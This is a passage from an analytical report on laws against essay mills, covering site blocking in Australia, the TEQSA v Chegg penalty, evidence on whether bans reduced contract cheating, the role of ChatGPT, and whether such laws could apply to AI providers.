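Platforms also sometimes missed paid advertisements that the law and their own rules prohibited. In November 2021, two years after the Irish ban, a reporter searched Facebook's public ad library and found eight active ads for custom essays, from three companies. The ads targeted Irish users of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. In one, the company promised that software would not flag its essays for plagiarism. Facebook said it would remove the ads, but three were still being removed when The Journal published *Facebook removes illegal ads for bespoke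 college essays which targeted Irish students*. By then QQI had identified more than 80 websites offering to help students in Ireland cheat.

Those advertisements also undermine the other half of Yates's argument. Two of the three companies offered custom essays alongside legitimate services such as proofreading. A student who sees such a company advertising openly on Instagram could reasonably assume that it is legal. The ban removes that excuse only for students who have heard of it, and laws rarely make the news when nobody is tried under them.

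The dozens of advertisers the BBC found suggest that England's ban has not stopped essay mills from advertising. The ban may have reduced the advertising, but there is no comparable count from before 2022. *Essay mills preying on vulnerable students three years after ban*, an article by student journalists at Cardiff Journalism, also suggests that sellers are easy to find. It reports that one student, Sanjana Srinivasan, received a barrage of messages from essay mills before she arrived in the UK. However, the article covers the whole UK, and the ban protects only students taking courses or qualifications in England.

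Srinivasan's experience points to a gap in the removal figures, because the sellers contacted her directly. Sellers do the same in Ireland, where QQI has warned that essay services place representatives or chatbots in college WhatsApp groups to wait for students to ask for help and then offer it, according to Beat 102 103's *Irish students targeted by cheating services in college WhatsApp groups*. QQI does not list Meta, which owns WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, among the companies with which it has an active reporting line. Even with such a line, a regulator could not search a private group chat the way it can search TikTok for essay advertisements, unless somebody in the group let it in.

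## What has Australia achieved by blocking sites and suing Chegg?

Australia has enforced its law far more than the other countries have. By June 2025 its higher education regulator, TEQSA, had blocked 475 cheating websites. In March 2026 it won a A$500,000 penalty against Chegg, an American company that sells homework help. Visits to known cheating sites fell after the blocking began, but sellers can move to new addresses or private messages, and it is unclear how much business they lost. Chegg was an unusual target because it is a listed company with written rules against cheating. No anonymous essay mill is known to have paid a penalty under the law.

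### The first blocking order

TEQSA began with assignmenthelp4you.com, a site apparently based in India that offered to write essays and dissertations for a fee. The Federal Court of Australia's *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Telstra Corporation Ltd* (2021) records that a TEQSA investigator took screenshots of the site over several months. The site had pages for particular Australian institutions and named their courses. Of the 70 institutions it listed, 54 were registered Australian providers. TEQSA's chief executive, Alistair Maclean, said in Times Higher Education's *First blood for Australian contract cheating law* (2021) that the agency chose this site because it believed it could demonstrate a breach.

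On 15 June 2021 a government lawyer emailed the site's operator and asked it to stop the advertising. Nobody replied. TEQSA went to court on 5 July, and the lawyer emailed again on 9 July. Later that day the site went offline. By 14 July its address showed a notice that the domain name was for sale, and a near-copy of the site was running at assignmenthelp2u.com. The copy had the same spelling errors and a leftover reference to the old name. After TEQSA added the new address to its case, the copy's homepage also disappeared, but its subpages stayed up and Google still listed them.

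On 7 October Justice Abraham ordered internet providers to block both addresses, reasoning that the operator would otherwise go back to the first one. The judge accepted that direct action against someone in India would be "difficult, if not impossible". The result was predictable, since nobody opposed the order and Australian courts had already granted all 14 applications for similar blocks on copyright-infringing sites.

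*Stop that site!* (Kelcey, Hammond and Lane, 2021) points out that the order bound 51 internet providers. Three corporate groups, Optus, Vocus and TPG, owned 50 of them, and the other was Telstra. TEQSA needed three months in court to block one seller, who had earlier taken at most five days to move.

The order did not cover search engines. *The fight for academic integrity* (Wolbers and Mahbub, 2021) reports that the results of a Google search for "cheat uni assignment service" five days after the order included three paid advertisements for the same or similar services. The article appeared on the website of MinterEllison, the law firm that later defended Chegg.

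### How a block works

To open a website, a computer first looks up the site's numerical IP address, usually on a Domain Name System (DNS) server run by the user's internet provider. Under DNS blocking, that server returns the address of a TEQSA page instead. A student who tries to visit an essay mill should then see a notice explaining that the site is blocked.

The 2021 order let providers use DNS blocking, refuse to carry traffic to the site's IP address, block the full web address of its pages, or agree on another method with TEQSA. DNS blocking was enough to comply, but it affects only customers who use their own provider's directory. Blocking an IP address also affects people who use a different directory, but unrelated websites often share an address and would be blocked too. Blocking particular pages is more precise, but most websites now encrypt their traffic, which hides the page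 address from the provider. Customers can avoid all three kinds of blocking with a virtual private network, which carries their traffic through another company's computers.

These technical gaps probably matter less than they seem to, because a student who finds one essay mill blocked can find another with a search instead of learning to get around the block.

New addresses are a bigger problem. A block applies to a domain name or IP address, but the seller still has its writers and customers and can copy its website to a new address in an afternoon. The order tried to deal with this by letting TEQSA notify the internet providers of any new address that it believed in good faith belonged to the same site. The providers had seven business days to object. If nobody objected and the court did not call the parties back, they had another 15 business days to block the address. A seller could therefore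 use a new address for more than four weeks after TEQSA had found it.

The order also had no effect outside Australia. Campus Morning Mail's *TEQSA wins against cheating website* noted that many international students were then studying from their home countries, where internet providers had no reason to follow an Australian ruling.

### Blocking without a court

TEQSA soon had far more sites to block than it could sensibly take to court one by one. According to EducationCareer's *TEQSA set on pro cheaters*, the agency had nearly finished investigating another 130.

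TEQSA found a quicker way to block sites, using an older law. Its *Lawful disruption of access to online services policy* explains that section 313(3) of the Telecommunications Act requires internet providers to give government agencies the help they reasonably need to enforce the criminal law and laws that impose fines. An agency can therefore ask providers to block a website without a court order. Wolbers and Mahbub noted that the communications regulator had used such requests to block more than 263 illegal gambling sites since 2019. TEQSA agreed a protocol for essay mills with the Communications Alliance, the telecoms industry body.

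In August 2022 TEQSA used the protocol for the first time, to block 40 sites. It said these sites together received about 450,000 visits a month from Australia, an average of about 11,000 each. The number of students involved must have been smaller, since some would have visited repeatedly and others would have looked without buying.

Information Age reported that TEQSA's database then held 2,333 suspected cheating sites, of which 579 were aimed at students in Australia. The first 40 sites it blocked were only 7% of those 579, but TEQSA had picked them from among the most visited. This was a sensible choice because a few sites got most of the traffic. TEQSA had blocked just over 150 sites by March 2023, according to its presentation slides published by INQAAHE (2023), an international network of quality agencies. These sites accounted for around 70% of Australian traffic to cheating sites.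 TEQSA knew of more than 400 others that it had not blocked.

The number of blocked sites reached 250 by the third round, according to the Minister for Education's *100 more cheating websites blocked*, and almost 370 by the time of TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect the integrity of higher education*. TEQSA later announced another 50, for a total of 422, and then 60 more, for a total of 475, in *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity*. Since 422 plus 60 is 482, TEQSA may have removed a few sites. TEQSA's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) confirms the total of 475, including 110 from that year.

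The social media figures are harder to compare because TEQSA has counted different things. Early on, TEQSA's *Continuing efforts to combat academic cheating services* reported that platforms including Meta, LinkedIn and Gumtree had removed more than 300 posts. *Cheating websites blocked* gave a total of 841 accounts when TEQSA had blocked almost 290 sites. The annual report counted 1,020 advertisements by June 2025. A figure of 925 accounts has also circulated. It falls between the last two totals, but an account can carry many advertisements, so the figures do not form a single series.

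None of these totals measures how many sellers were put out of business. One operator can run many sites, so the 475 blocked sites could belong to far fewer than 475 companies.

The protocol also removed the safeguard of court review before a site is blocked. In the 2021 case, a judge examined the evidence first, and the operator could have objected in court. Under the protocol, TEQSA decides, and an owner who disagrees can fill in the complaint form on TEQSA's *Blocked commercial academic cheating services* page. The risk of a mistake is small for a site that advertises custom essays with guaranteed grades, but it would be larger for a tutoring or study site that some students use to cheat and others use honestly.

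### What happened to the customers

The best evidence that blocking works is a fall in visits. TEQSA's *More cheating websites blocked* reported that Australian traffic to cheating services in September to November 2022 was 50% lower than in the same months of 2021. Chatbots can't have caused the fall, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only on the last day of that period.

But other things had also changed since late 2021, when many Australian students were still studying and taking exams at home because of the pandemic, which made cheating easier. The figures also presumably cover only sites TEQSA had identified, so a mill that moved to a new address would disappear from the count until TEQSA found it again. The blocks probably did reduce visits to the listed sites, but the sellers' business is unlikely to have fallen by as much as half.

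Internet providers redirect people who try to open a blocked site to a page that, according to TEQSA's annual report, received more than 49,000 visits in 2024–25, or about 4,100 a month. That is less than 1% of the traffic that the first 40 sites alone had before the blocks. Some people may never have reached the page, because browsers often show a security warning when a provider redirects an encrypted site. Even so, few people seem to be trying the old addresses any more. Former visitors may have given up on buying essays or found another seller.

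Some sellers now approach students directly. TEQSA's *Sector alert* of April 2024 described operators promoting their services more aggressively and more often targeting their own customers for blackmail and identity theft. They contacted students by email and through class groups on messaging apps. By February 2026, according to TEQSA's *Sector alert* (2026), recruiters were reportedly approaching students on campus and collecting their contact details. Some were said to be threatening to blackmail former customers unless they signed up other students.

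Internet providers can't block in-person conversations, and they could block a messaging app only by cutting off everyone else who uses it. Many private chats are also encrypted, so even the company that runs the app can't search them for advertisements. In 2026, TEQSA therefore advised universities to warn students about infiltrated class groups, give them a way to alert campus security, and take down posters and business cards.

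Blocking may well have encouraged sellers in Australia to message students privately, but some would probably have done so anyway. Sellers also message students directly in Ireland and the UK, where regulators have no comparable blocking programme.

### The case against Chegg

TEQSA sued Chegg in October 2024 over a service called Expert Q&A. Subscribers in Australia paid between about $14 and $29 a month for a package that included it. They could upload a question, and an expert engaged by Chegg's Indian subsidiary would write an answer, which other subscribers could also read. Chegg eventually admitted to breaking the law on three occasions and agreed on a penalty with TEQSA. The judge still had to assess the agreement, and in *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc*, Justice Lenehan (2026) found that the agreed facts amounted to a breach and that the penalty was appropriate.

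All three cases involved students at Monash University in Melbourne.

- **A database exam.** On 1 November 2021 a student uploaded screenshots of an electronic exam that had to be finished that day. An expert answered, and the student handed in work that was wholly or substantially the expert's.
- **A programming assignment.** In January 2022 a subscriber uploaded two tasks from a Python course, worth six marks each. Two experts answered them. Another student found the answers on the site and submitted work based on them.
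- **An engineering assignment.** On about 1 May 2022 a student uploaded an assignment on water flow, and an expert had posted a handwritten solution by the next day. The work the student later submitted contained identical errors. "I relied on Chegg to complete this assignment," the student told Monash.

The judgment calls the three students A, B and E and does not explain why there is no C or D. TEQSA's original claim may have included two more students.

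Chegg's rules prohibited all of this. Subscribers had to agree not to submit Chegg's material as their own and to follow an "Honor Code" against cheating, and the website reminded them of the code whenever they posted a question. Chegg also told its experts not to answer exam questions and trained them to look for words such as "exam", "test" and "quiz". Yet its experts answered the engineering task, which was clearly marked as an assignment, and the other two, which showed how many marks each question was worth.

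The parties agreed that either Chegg's procedures were inadequate or people had not followed them properly. The agreed facts don't establish which, or why four experts missed the signs. They do show that the reminders had little effect on the students, who could ignore them.

Chegg's Honor Code resembled the disclaimers on essay mill websites, but Chegg backed it with training and instructions, and gave Monash the details of subscribers who had uploaded the questions and viewed the answers. These measures were not a defence, because TEQSA did not have to prove that Chegg intended to help anyone cheat, but they did help Chegg when the judge assessed the penalty. The judge took into account the lack of evidence that Chegg had acted deliberately or that senior managers had been involved.

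The judge gave little weight to an American lawsuit by Chegg's investors. A court in California had ruled that the investors' evidence could support a finding that students were using Expert Q&A to cheat and that Chegg knew it. Chegg settled that case without admitting anything, so no court decided whether either claim was true.

### What counts as "work"

The Australian law prohibits providing or undertaking "work" for students where it forms a substantial part of an assessment, but does not define "work". The word could mean either the finished answer or the effort that goes into it. The parties told Justice Lenehan that Chegg had broken the law under either meaning, but the judge still chose to settle the question and held that "work" means intellectual labour.

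One reason was that people "undertake" an activity, and the Act uses the same verb for study, research and the assessment that a student has to complete personally. The judge also considered Parliament's aim, which was to stop the conduct of people who provide cheating services. A definition based on the product would encourage "arid disputes" over whether that conduct had produced anything. Someone who whispers answers to a student during an exam, for instance, may leave no document behind but has clearly done some of the student's work.

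This reading makes it harder for a seller to avoid liability on a technicality. It may apply less clearly to a site that sells old essays from a database, because the writer finished the work before the buyer's assignment existed. The programming case nearly raised that problem, because the experts had written the answers for a different subscriber. The judge could resolve it easily because the Act did not require TEQSA to prove that Chegg had provided the service to a particular student.

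Chegg could not blame its experts either. According to the parties, the experts were Chegg's agents because its subsidiary engaged them on Chegg's behalf, and Chegg trained them, instructed them and owned their answers. Even if they were not its agents, Chegg had arranged for them to do the work, and the law also prohibits making such arrangements. An essay mill that outsources its orders to freelancers would face the same argument.

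Later courts will probably start from this judgment, but Chegg had already admitted the contraventions, so nobody had much reason to argue for a narrower reading. A company that contested a similar case might argue for one, particularly if software had written the answers, since the judge did not have to consider whether a machine can perform intellectual labour.

### How much did the penalty hurt?

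The maximum penalty was A$555,000 for each contravention, or A$1,665,000 for all three. Chegg paid A$500,000, 30% of that total, plus A$150,000 towards TEQSA's legal costs.

The judge compared the penalty with Chegg's revenue to see whether the company could treat it as a cost of doing business. The parties gave the revenue only in US dollars. The comparison below assumes an exchange rate of 65 to 70 US cents per Australian dollar.

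| Chegg's revenue | Amount | Penalty as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2022 | US$8.8 million | About 4% |
| Australia, 2025 | US$2.2 million | 15–16% |
| Worldwide, 2025 | US$330 million | About 0.1% |

The judge thought the penalty would "sting", and it probably did, given the size of Chegg's Australian business in 2025. But that business had shrunk by three-quarters since 2022, as Chegg lost most of its subscribers. The same penalty would have been about two weeks of Chegg's Australian revenue in 2022, when the last of the contraventions took place, so Chegg could have absorbed it much more easily if TEQSA had sued sooner.

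TEQSA proved only three cheating incidents at Chegg, which had about 117,000 Australian subscribers in 2022, so fining it a large part of its revenue would have been hard to justify. The maximum fine rises with each contravention, and if TEQSA had proved about two dozen, the maximum would have equalled Chegg's entire Australian revenue for 2022. But proving each contravention requires evidence of a particular task and the answer to it.

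The case was also slow. The court gave judgment on 27 March 2026, nearly four years after the last contravention. TEQSA waited more than two years to sue, and the case then took 17 months even though Chegg settled before the hearing. England's six-month time limit would have ruled out a prosecution long before TEQSA sued.

Since May 2022, Chegg has introduced regular Honor Code reminders for Australian users, updated its experts' training and appointed new academic advisers. The judge doubted whether these measures would work, which is understandable because the earlier reminders and training had failed.

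### Why Chegg and not an essay mill?

TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws* called the ruling the first of its kind in Australia. So in more than five years, the only company to pay a penalty under the law was one that told its customers not to cheat. Mills that openly sold custom essays had some of their web addresses blocked but paid no penalty.

The simplest explanation is that TEQSA could find Chegg, which had a parent company with a known address, a stock market listing and lawyers who answered letters. Nobody replied to emails sent to the essay mill assignmenthelp4you.com. The location of the writers made little difference, since both Chegg's experts and the people behind the essay mill appeared to be in India. New Zealand's police could also find the owners of Assignment4U, who lived in Auckland.

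TEQSA could also prove its case. Monash noticed the suspicious work and reported it, and two of the students admitted using Chegg. Chegg had records linking accounts to questions and answers, and gave Monash the relevant details when asked. An anonymous mill is unlikely to do that for a university. Keeping records and sharing them made Chegg the more responsible business, but also made it easier to sue.

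The choice to sue Chegg can also be defended, because a regulator with a small budget should go after the companies that reach the most students, and Chegg was a very large supplier. If each of its Australian subscribers had visited four times a month, Chegg would have had more Australian traffic than the first 40 blocked mills combined. Many of those subscribers presumably used it to understand their homework, so this does not make Chegg a bigger source of cheating. But a company of that size can change its product for all its customers at once, and its competitors will notice the penalty. Fear of the law may also have driven out some smaller sellers. Information Age reported in 2022 that many operators had abandoned the Australian market, although it did not name any.

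Both explanations are partly right, but the evidence for the first is stronger. The court papers show in detail why TEQSA could sue Chegg and could not realistically sue the operators in India. The evidence that the penalty disciplined large suppliers is mostly Chegg's own improvements, which the judge doubted, and a hope that other companies will be more careful.

After the case, those homework services can protect themselves by refusing more assessment questions, which is what the law intends. The worry is that they could also keep fewer records and be slower to help universities. The judge counted Chegg's "moderate level of cooperation" in its favour, but Chegg had not itself reported the contraventions to TEQSA. The judge did not say how much smaller the penalty would have been if it had, which a company in its position would want to know.

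## Did the bans reduce contract cheating?

No known study shows that a ban reduced contract cheating. The trade in custom essays has shrunk sharply since 2022, but chatbots are a much better explanation for this than the law. Many of the students who stopped paying for essays are probably using AI instead of writing their own.

### What evidence would show an effect

The best evidence would come from asking students the same questions before and after a ban, both in the country that passed it and in a similar country that did not. Cheating can rise or fall for many reasons, but most would affect both countries, so subtracting the change in the second country from the change in the first would give an estimate of the ban's effect.

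England offered an unusually good opportunity to measure a ban's effect, because its ban does not protect students in Scotland or Wales, who attend similar universities and gained access to ChatGPT on the same day. A survey comparing the two groups would be imperfect, since a mill that feared the English law might stop advertising throughout the UK. It would still have been far better evidence than anything now available, but no such survey has turned up.

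Detecting a ban's effect could take a very large survey. If 2% of students admit to buying work and a ban reduces that by a quarter, to 1.5%, researchers would need about 11,000 students in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, by a standard calculation. They would need about twice as many if they also compared the fall with the change in another country. The 71 samples in Newton's 2018 review averaged fewer than 800 students. Surveys of the usual size could therefore miss a worthwhile effect.

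Australia has figures from before and after its ban, but the rise from about 2% to 7.9% comes from the method Guy Curtis's team used for the later estimate, which rewarded truthful answers. HR Career's *Cheating seen higher than ever* dates the team's survey of 4,098 students to the end of 2020, shortly after the ban became law, so students may also have been admitting to essays they bought before the ban.

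The same survey estimated that 11.4% of students got pre-written work from file-sharing sites. If a study measured only custom essays, a move to those sites could look like a fall in cheating. Repeating the survey with the same method would show whether either figure has changed since 2020, but no repeat has turned up.

The most direct test of the laws is *The law and the outlaw*, in which Amigud and Dawson examined one part of the market when 18 jurisdictions had a ban. They found sellers working "in plain sight", offering services both to and from places that prohibited them. The bans had clearly not removed the sellers. They might have reduced the number of sellers, but checking that would require a count from before the bans. Amigud and Dawson complained that supporters of prohibition "fail to demonstrate the effectiveness of their proposed approach" (quoted in Campus Morning Mail's *Contract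 cheating*), and that criticism still holds.

### Do students care whether it is illegal?

A ban on sellers might deter students even though it doesn't punish them. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia tested something close to this by asking more than 7,000 students on three continents whether outsourcing assignments was against the law. According to Times Higher Education's *Study casts doubt on whether anti-cheating laws work* (2021), 24% said yes, 22% said no, and 54% were unsure. Students who thought outsourcing was legal were only slightly more likely to admit doing it.

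Dawson, who also worked on this survey, said he had assumed that students who believed cheating was illegal "probably wouldn't do it". He argued that a law deters people only if they think they are likely to be caught and the punishment is severe enough. A supply-side ban meets neither condition for students.

An important weakness of the survey is that it compared students who held different beliefs about the law. Students who buy essays may be more likely than others to have looked it up, which would hide some of the deterrent effect. But the large number of students who were unsure about the law weakens the case for expecting these laws to change students' attitudes, because a law can't deter people who don't know about it.

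Michael Draper, who helped draft the English legislation, was more optimistic. He told Times Higher Education in March 2023 that many essay companies still appeared to be operating but that the law had deterred students. The offences had been in force for eight months by then, and the article gives no data to support his claim.

A ban could also reduce cheating among students who have never heard of it, by making essays harder to find or more expensive. Evidence of that would have to come from the sellers' side of the market.

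### Sellers who left and sellers who adapted

Some mills do seem to have withdrawn. Besides the operators said to have abandoned Australia, mills have reportedly left Ireland and refused customers in Austria. This is believable, because a mill that sells worldwide loses little revenue by leaving one small country and avoids the risk of a fine. However, its departure reduces cheating only if its customers don't find another seller. In Ireland they could have found one easily, since the regulator was still finding essay advertisements on TikTok and YouTube in 2025.

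Other sellers stayed in Australia but moved from public websites to class group chats and, by 2026, to recruiting on campus. Some now sell help with supervised exams. SBS News (2026) reported that sellers use the Chinese social media platform Douyin to promote small cameras disguised as buttons and paired with wireless earpieces. Some of the cameras can vibrate a set number of times to indicate an answer.

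SBS reported that a University of Sydney student left an economics exam in June 2026 and found some of its questions on Douyin. Sellers were using images of the questions to show that their cameras could capture an exam paper in real time. The university later confirmed that people using hidden cameras had leaked material from 10 subjects during that exam period.

Supervised exams are a more likely cause of this than the blocking of essay sites, because students who can use a chatbot at home need a hidden accomplice mainly in rooms where chatbots aren't allowed. Whatever the cause, some people evidently still find it worthwhile to sell cheating services in Australia six years after the ban.

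Website traffic is the best numerical evidence about the sellers, but TEQSA's figure of a 50% fall in visits has no comparison from a country that did not block the sites. If visits there fell by 40%, for example, most of the Australian fall probably had other causes, such as the return to campus. If they stayed level, the case for blocking would be much stronger. Web analytics companies estimate past visits to individual sites, so a researcher may still be able to make this comparison.

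### ChatGPT and the collapse of the Kenyan trade

England's offences took effect in June 2022, and Australia started blocking sites in large numbers that August. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free program that can write essays, in November. Comparing the essay trade before and after either measure would therefore also capture any effect of ChatGPT. New Zealand's ban came 11 years before ChatGPT, which left plenty of time for a fair test, but no before-and-after measurement has turned up there either.

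Kenya's ghostwriting industry shows how large ChatGPT's effect may have been. In September 2026 the New York Times reported on what had happened to Nairobi's ghostwriters. According to a summary in The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*, researchers estimated that at least 40,000 people there were writing other people's homework at the industry's peak early this decade. The industry has since shrunk to almost nothing.

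One of the writers, Teresios Bundi, began in 2011 with a two-page essay about the health benefits of a fruit he had never heard of. It took him three hours and paid $7. He estimates he wrote more than 2,500 essays over 12 years. He also started a business that charged $40 to $70 a paper. He filled a rented house with desks and mattresses so the students he hired could write between classes and sleep when they had to.

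The essay mill laws are unlikely to have ended Kenya's essay-writing trade. Kenyan writers also served American students, and American states had banned essay selling decades earlier with little effect. Transcription, another common online job in Kenya, was not banned, but that work also began to disappear in 2017 as software became able to do it. Employers told one transcriber, Frida Mwangi, to correct the software's output instead.

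The remaining essay work is similar. Most of it is "humanising", which means editing AI-written papers so that detection software won't flag them. One writer, who drafts with AI and rewrites by hand, told the New York Times that business was as good as ever. Draper predicted in 2023 that sellers would use chatbots themselves and offer to revise or fact-check a student's first draft. Imperial College researcher Thomas Lancaster expected copy-editing to be the industry's big growth area, though the trade as a whole does not now appear to be growing.

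The Kenyan evidence has gaps. The 40,000 figure is an estimate, and "almost nothing" is a description of 2026 rather than a count. But even if several thousand writers are still working, the fall is far larger than any attributed to a ban.

This does not mean that students are cheating less. The Next Web also reports that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in August 2026 that AI could answer almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum. At the University of New South Wales in Sydney, proven cases of contract cheating fell from 232 in 2023 to 132 in 2024, while reports of unauthorised AI use more than tripled. This pattern is consistent with students replacing paid writers with chatbots, though staff may also have started looking harder for AI.

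### What Chegg's decline suggests

Chegg, the homework company that TEQSA sued, sold its services both in Australia and elsewhere, so its figures offer a rough way to separate Australian causes from worldwide ones. The figures come from Lenehan's judgment.

| | 2022 | Latest figure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subscribers in Australia** | 117,216 | 33,140 (2026) | 72% |
| **Subscribers worldwide** | 8.1 million | 2.87 million (2025) | 65% |
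| **Revenue in Australia** | US$8.8 million | US$2.2 million (2025) | 75% |
| **Revenue worldwide** | US$729 million | US$330 million (2025) | 55% |

If Chegg had lost Australian subscribers at the worldwide rate, it would have kept about 41,500 of them. It kept about 8,400 fewer than that. So roughly 90% of the Australian loss matches Chegg's worldwide decline, and at most about 10% could be due to the Australian law or anything else specific to the country. By revenue, the unexplained share is about 27%, though exchange rates and differences in what Chegg sold in each country could account for some of it.

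The most likely worldwide cause is AI. When Chegg's share price plunged in 2023, the company blamed students' move to ChatGPT, according to *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* (2024). A company with falling sales has an interest in blaming an outside force, but the timing fits this explanation.

The comparison still proves little about the ban. Australia had already outlawed cheating services by 2022, so the figures can't show what happened when the law began. At most they could reflect later enforcement, and TEQSA did not sue until October 2024. The Australian subscriber count is also more recent than the worldwide one, which exaggerates the gap if Chegg was still losing customers. Subscriptions could also have fallen without students cheating less.

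### Evidence from piracy and DDoS-for-hire sites

Researchers have measured the effects of action against suppliers much more carefully in two other online trades, pirated films and cyberattacks for hire. Their results can help us judge what blocking essay mills might achieve.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) is the main piracy study. Courts ordered British internet providers to block one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, then 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. For the 2014 blocks, the study used monthly browsing records from 24,620 internet users. The blocks applied to the whole country, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, it compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all, because the heavy users should have changed most if the blocks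 changed behaviour.

After the 2014 blocks on piracy sites, people who had used the blocked sites visited legal streaming sites 7–12% more than they otherwise would have. For each extra monthly visit someone had made to the blocked sites beforehand, their legal visits rose about 1% more. Legal streaming was still uncommon, so the overall increase was only about one extra visit per person every four to six months. Users also visited the remaining piracy sites less, but the researchers did not claim a size for this effect because heavy users had already been cutting down slightly before the blocks.

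Blocking The Pirate Bay alone had not worked. Its users went to other piracy sites or used virtual private networks, and their legal viewing rose only briefly, if at all. The researchers concluded that when many sites disappear at once, users are less likely to know another good one and have to spend time finding one and learning to use it.

Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, found that closing a single piracy site can move some of its users to a legal service. In 2015 Brazilian police shut down MegafilmesHD, a popular and convenient site that specialised in films in Portuguese. The researchers followed 2,557 internet users for three months before and after the shutdown. Afterwards, the site's users made 20% more visits to similar piracy sites, but also 6% more visits to Netflix. Students and the unemployed were the least likely to move to Netflix, probably because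 they couldn't afford it. This is discouraging for bans on essay mills, whose customers are nearly all students.

Both studies cover only three months after each action. Danaher has acknowledged that the lasting effects are unknown, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. The research centre behind the studies receives unrestricted funding from the film industry's trade association, although the researchers say the association had no control over their work.

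A DDoS attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars. They claim their customers are testing their own servers, much as essay mills claim to sell study aids.

In December 2022 police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized the addresses of 11, nine of which they had also targeted in December. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results with several independent sources, including decoy machines that record attempted attacks and booters' own published attack totals. It compared the weekly number of attacks with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

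| Action | Visits to the targeted sites | Wider effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK, 2012:** block on one piracy site | Down 80–95% | More visits to other piracy sites; no lasting rise in legal viewing | Three months observed |
| **UK, 2013:** block on 19 piracy sites | Down 80–90% | Legal viewing up 8% | Three months observed |
| **UK, 2014:** block on 53 piracy sites | Down 88% | Legal viewing up 7–12% | Three months observed |
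| **Brazil, 2015:** closure of one piracy site | Down over 90% | Visits to similar piracy sites up 20%; Netflix visits up 6% | Three months observed |
| **December 2022:** seizure of 49 booter addresses | Down 80–90% | Attacks down 20–40% | About six weeks at most |
| **May 2023:** seizure of 13 booter addresses | Down about 70% at first | No clear change in attacks | None measurable |

Even the 20–40% may be too generous, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

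Many of the booters recovered quickly. Of the 48 in the first seizure, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and all 11 in the second did. Some had prepared. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter that lost its address in an earlier operation, in 2018, but had registered a spare six months before. Customers could log in at the new address with their old passwords, and within three days it was among the world's million most popular websites.

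However, the booters that returned after December 2022 drew 80–90% less traffic than before. The number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken over the business or that users found other methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that such sites reported, had also survived both operations. Judged only by visits to the seized sites, the takedown would have looked like a lasting success, and TEQSA's traffic figures for essay mills could mislead in the same way.

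Police had seized another 53 addresses by April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that such operations are worthwhile, because if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and served only committed criminals, "that alone would be a win". The same argument could apply to essay mills. A student who panics the night before a deadline may give up if the first few sites don't open, even if a determined cheat keeps looking.

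Warning customers worked better for a while. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. The comparison with other countries makes this better evidence than any available for the essay mill laws. The campaign also suggests that those laws might do more if students heard about them when they searched for an essay.

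### The effect on mills and the effect on cheating

The piracy results make it more plausible that blocking hurt the mills in Australia. TEQSA blocked 40 popular sites at once and kept adding others, so its blocking was closer to the larger British piracy blocks than to the failed block on The Pirate Bay. The best-known mills probably lost Australian customers as a result, at least for some months. There is no comparable reason to think the laws in England, New Zealand, Ireland or Austria did much damage to the trade, beyond persuading some companies to stay away.

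It is much less certain that cheating fell among students in Australia. Some who found a site blocked in late 2022 may have done the work themselves, but the booter results suggest that others found a new seller within weeks. A small reduction in cheating is possible, perhaps even likely, for the short period between the first large round of blocking and the spread of ChatGPT. Nobody measured whether this happened, so supporters of these laws should not claim it as an achievement.

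Blocking piracy sites in Britain moved some film fans to legal subscription services, as the authorities wanted, but students who lost an essay mill in 2023 could turn to a chatbot, which was cheaper and faster and did not involve a stranger who might blackmail them. Chatbots have probably taken far more business from essay mills than any law has, but they did so by making it easier for students to hand in work they did not write.

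## Do essay mill laws cover AI services?

The English and Australian laws may already cover general AI chatbots. Their wording is so broad that a company like OpenAI could break them when ChatGPT writes a student's essay, even if its terms forbid cheating. No court has decided the question, and there is no known case against an AI company under an essay mill law. The laws apply more clearly to apps sold to students for writing or disguising essays, but firms were still openly promoting such apps in 2026.

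### How a chatbot could break the law

Noëlle Gaumann and Michael Veale of University College London set out the argument in *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* (2024). They compared the laws with what chatbots do and looked for anything that would exempt a general-purpose AI company.

The laws differ in the kind of help they forbid. A student can ask a chatbot to correct grammar, find sources, draft an outline, co-write an essay or write all of it. The laws of New Zealand, California and New York seem to cover only finished or nearly finished assignments. The English and Australian laws also cover parts of an assignment, and Maryland's covers research, so those laws might apply to an outline. A chatbot that writes a whole essay does what all of these laws describe.

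In most places, an AI company's main protection is that a prosecutor must prove knowledge or intent. Chatbots answer users automatically, so the company's staff may never see a student's request. Austria's test is easier for a prosecutor to meet, because it depends on what the company could assume from the circumstances. Gaumann and Veale suggest that price is one of those circumstances. Someone who pays a large sum for an essay probably means to hand it in, while someone who gets one for almost nothing may just want information. This distinction seems weak, because a student who pastes in the essay title, word limit and marking criteria has made the purpose fairly clear at any price.

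England and Australia removed most of these requirements so that essay mills could not use disclaimers to avoid liability. A chatbot company's rule against academic dishonesty is legally much like a disclaimer, so it also gives the company little protection.

A free chatbot is probably not exempt from England's essay mill law. The offence applies only to businesses, but internet law has long treated free websites that earn money from advertising as commercial. Gaumann and Veale also point out that free chatbots are part of their makers' business strategies.

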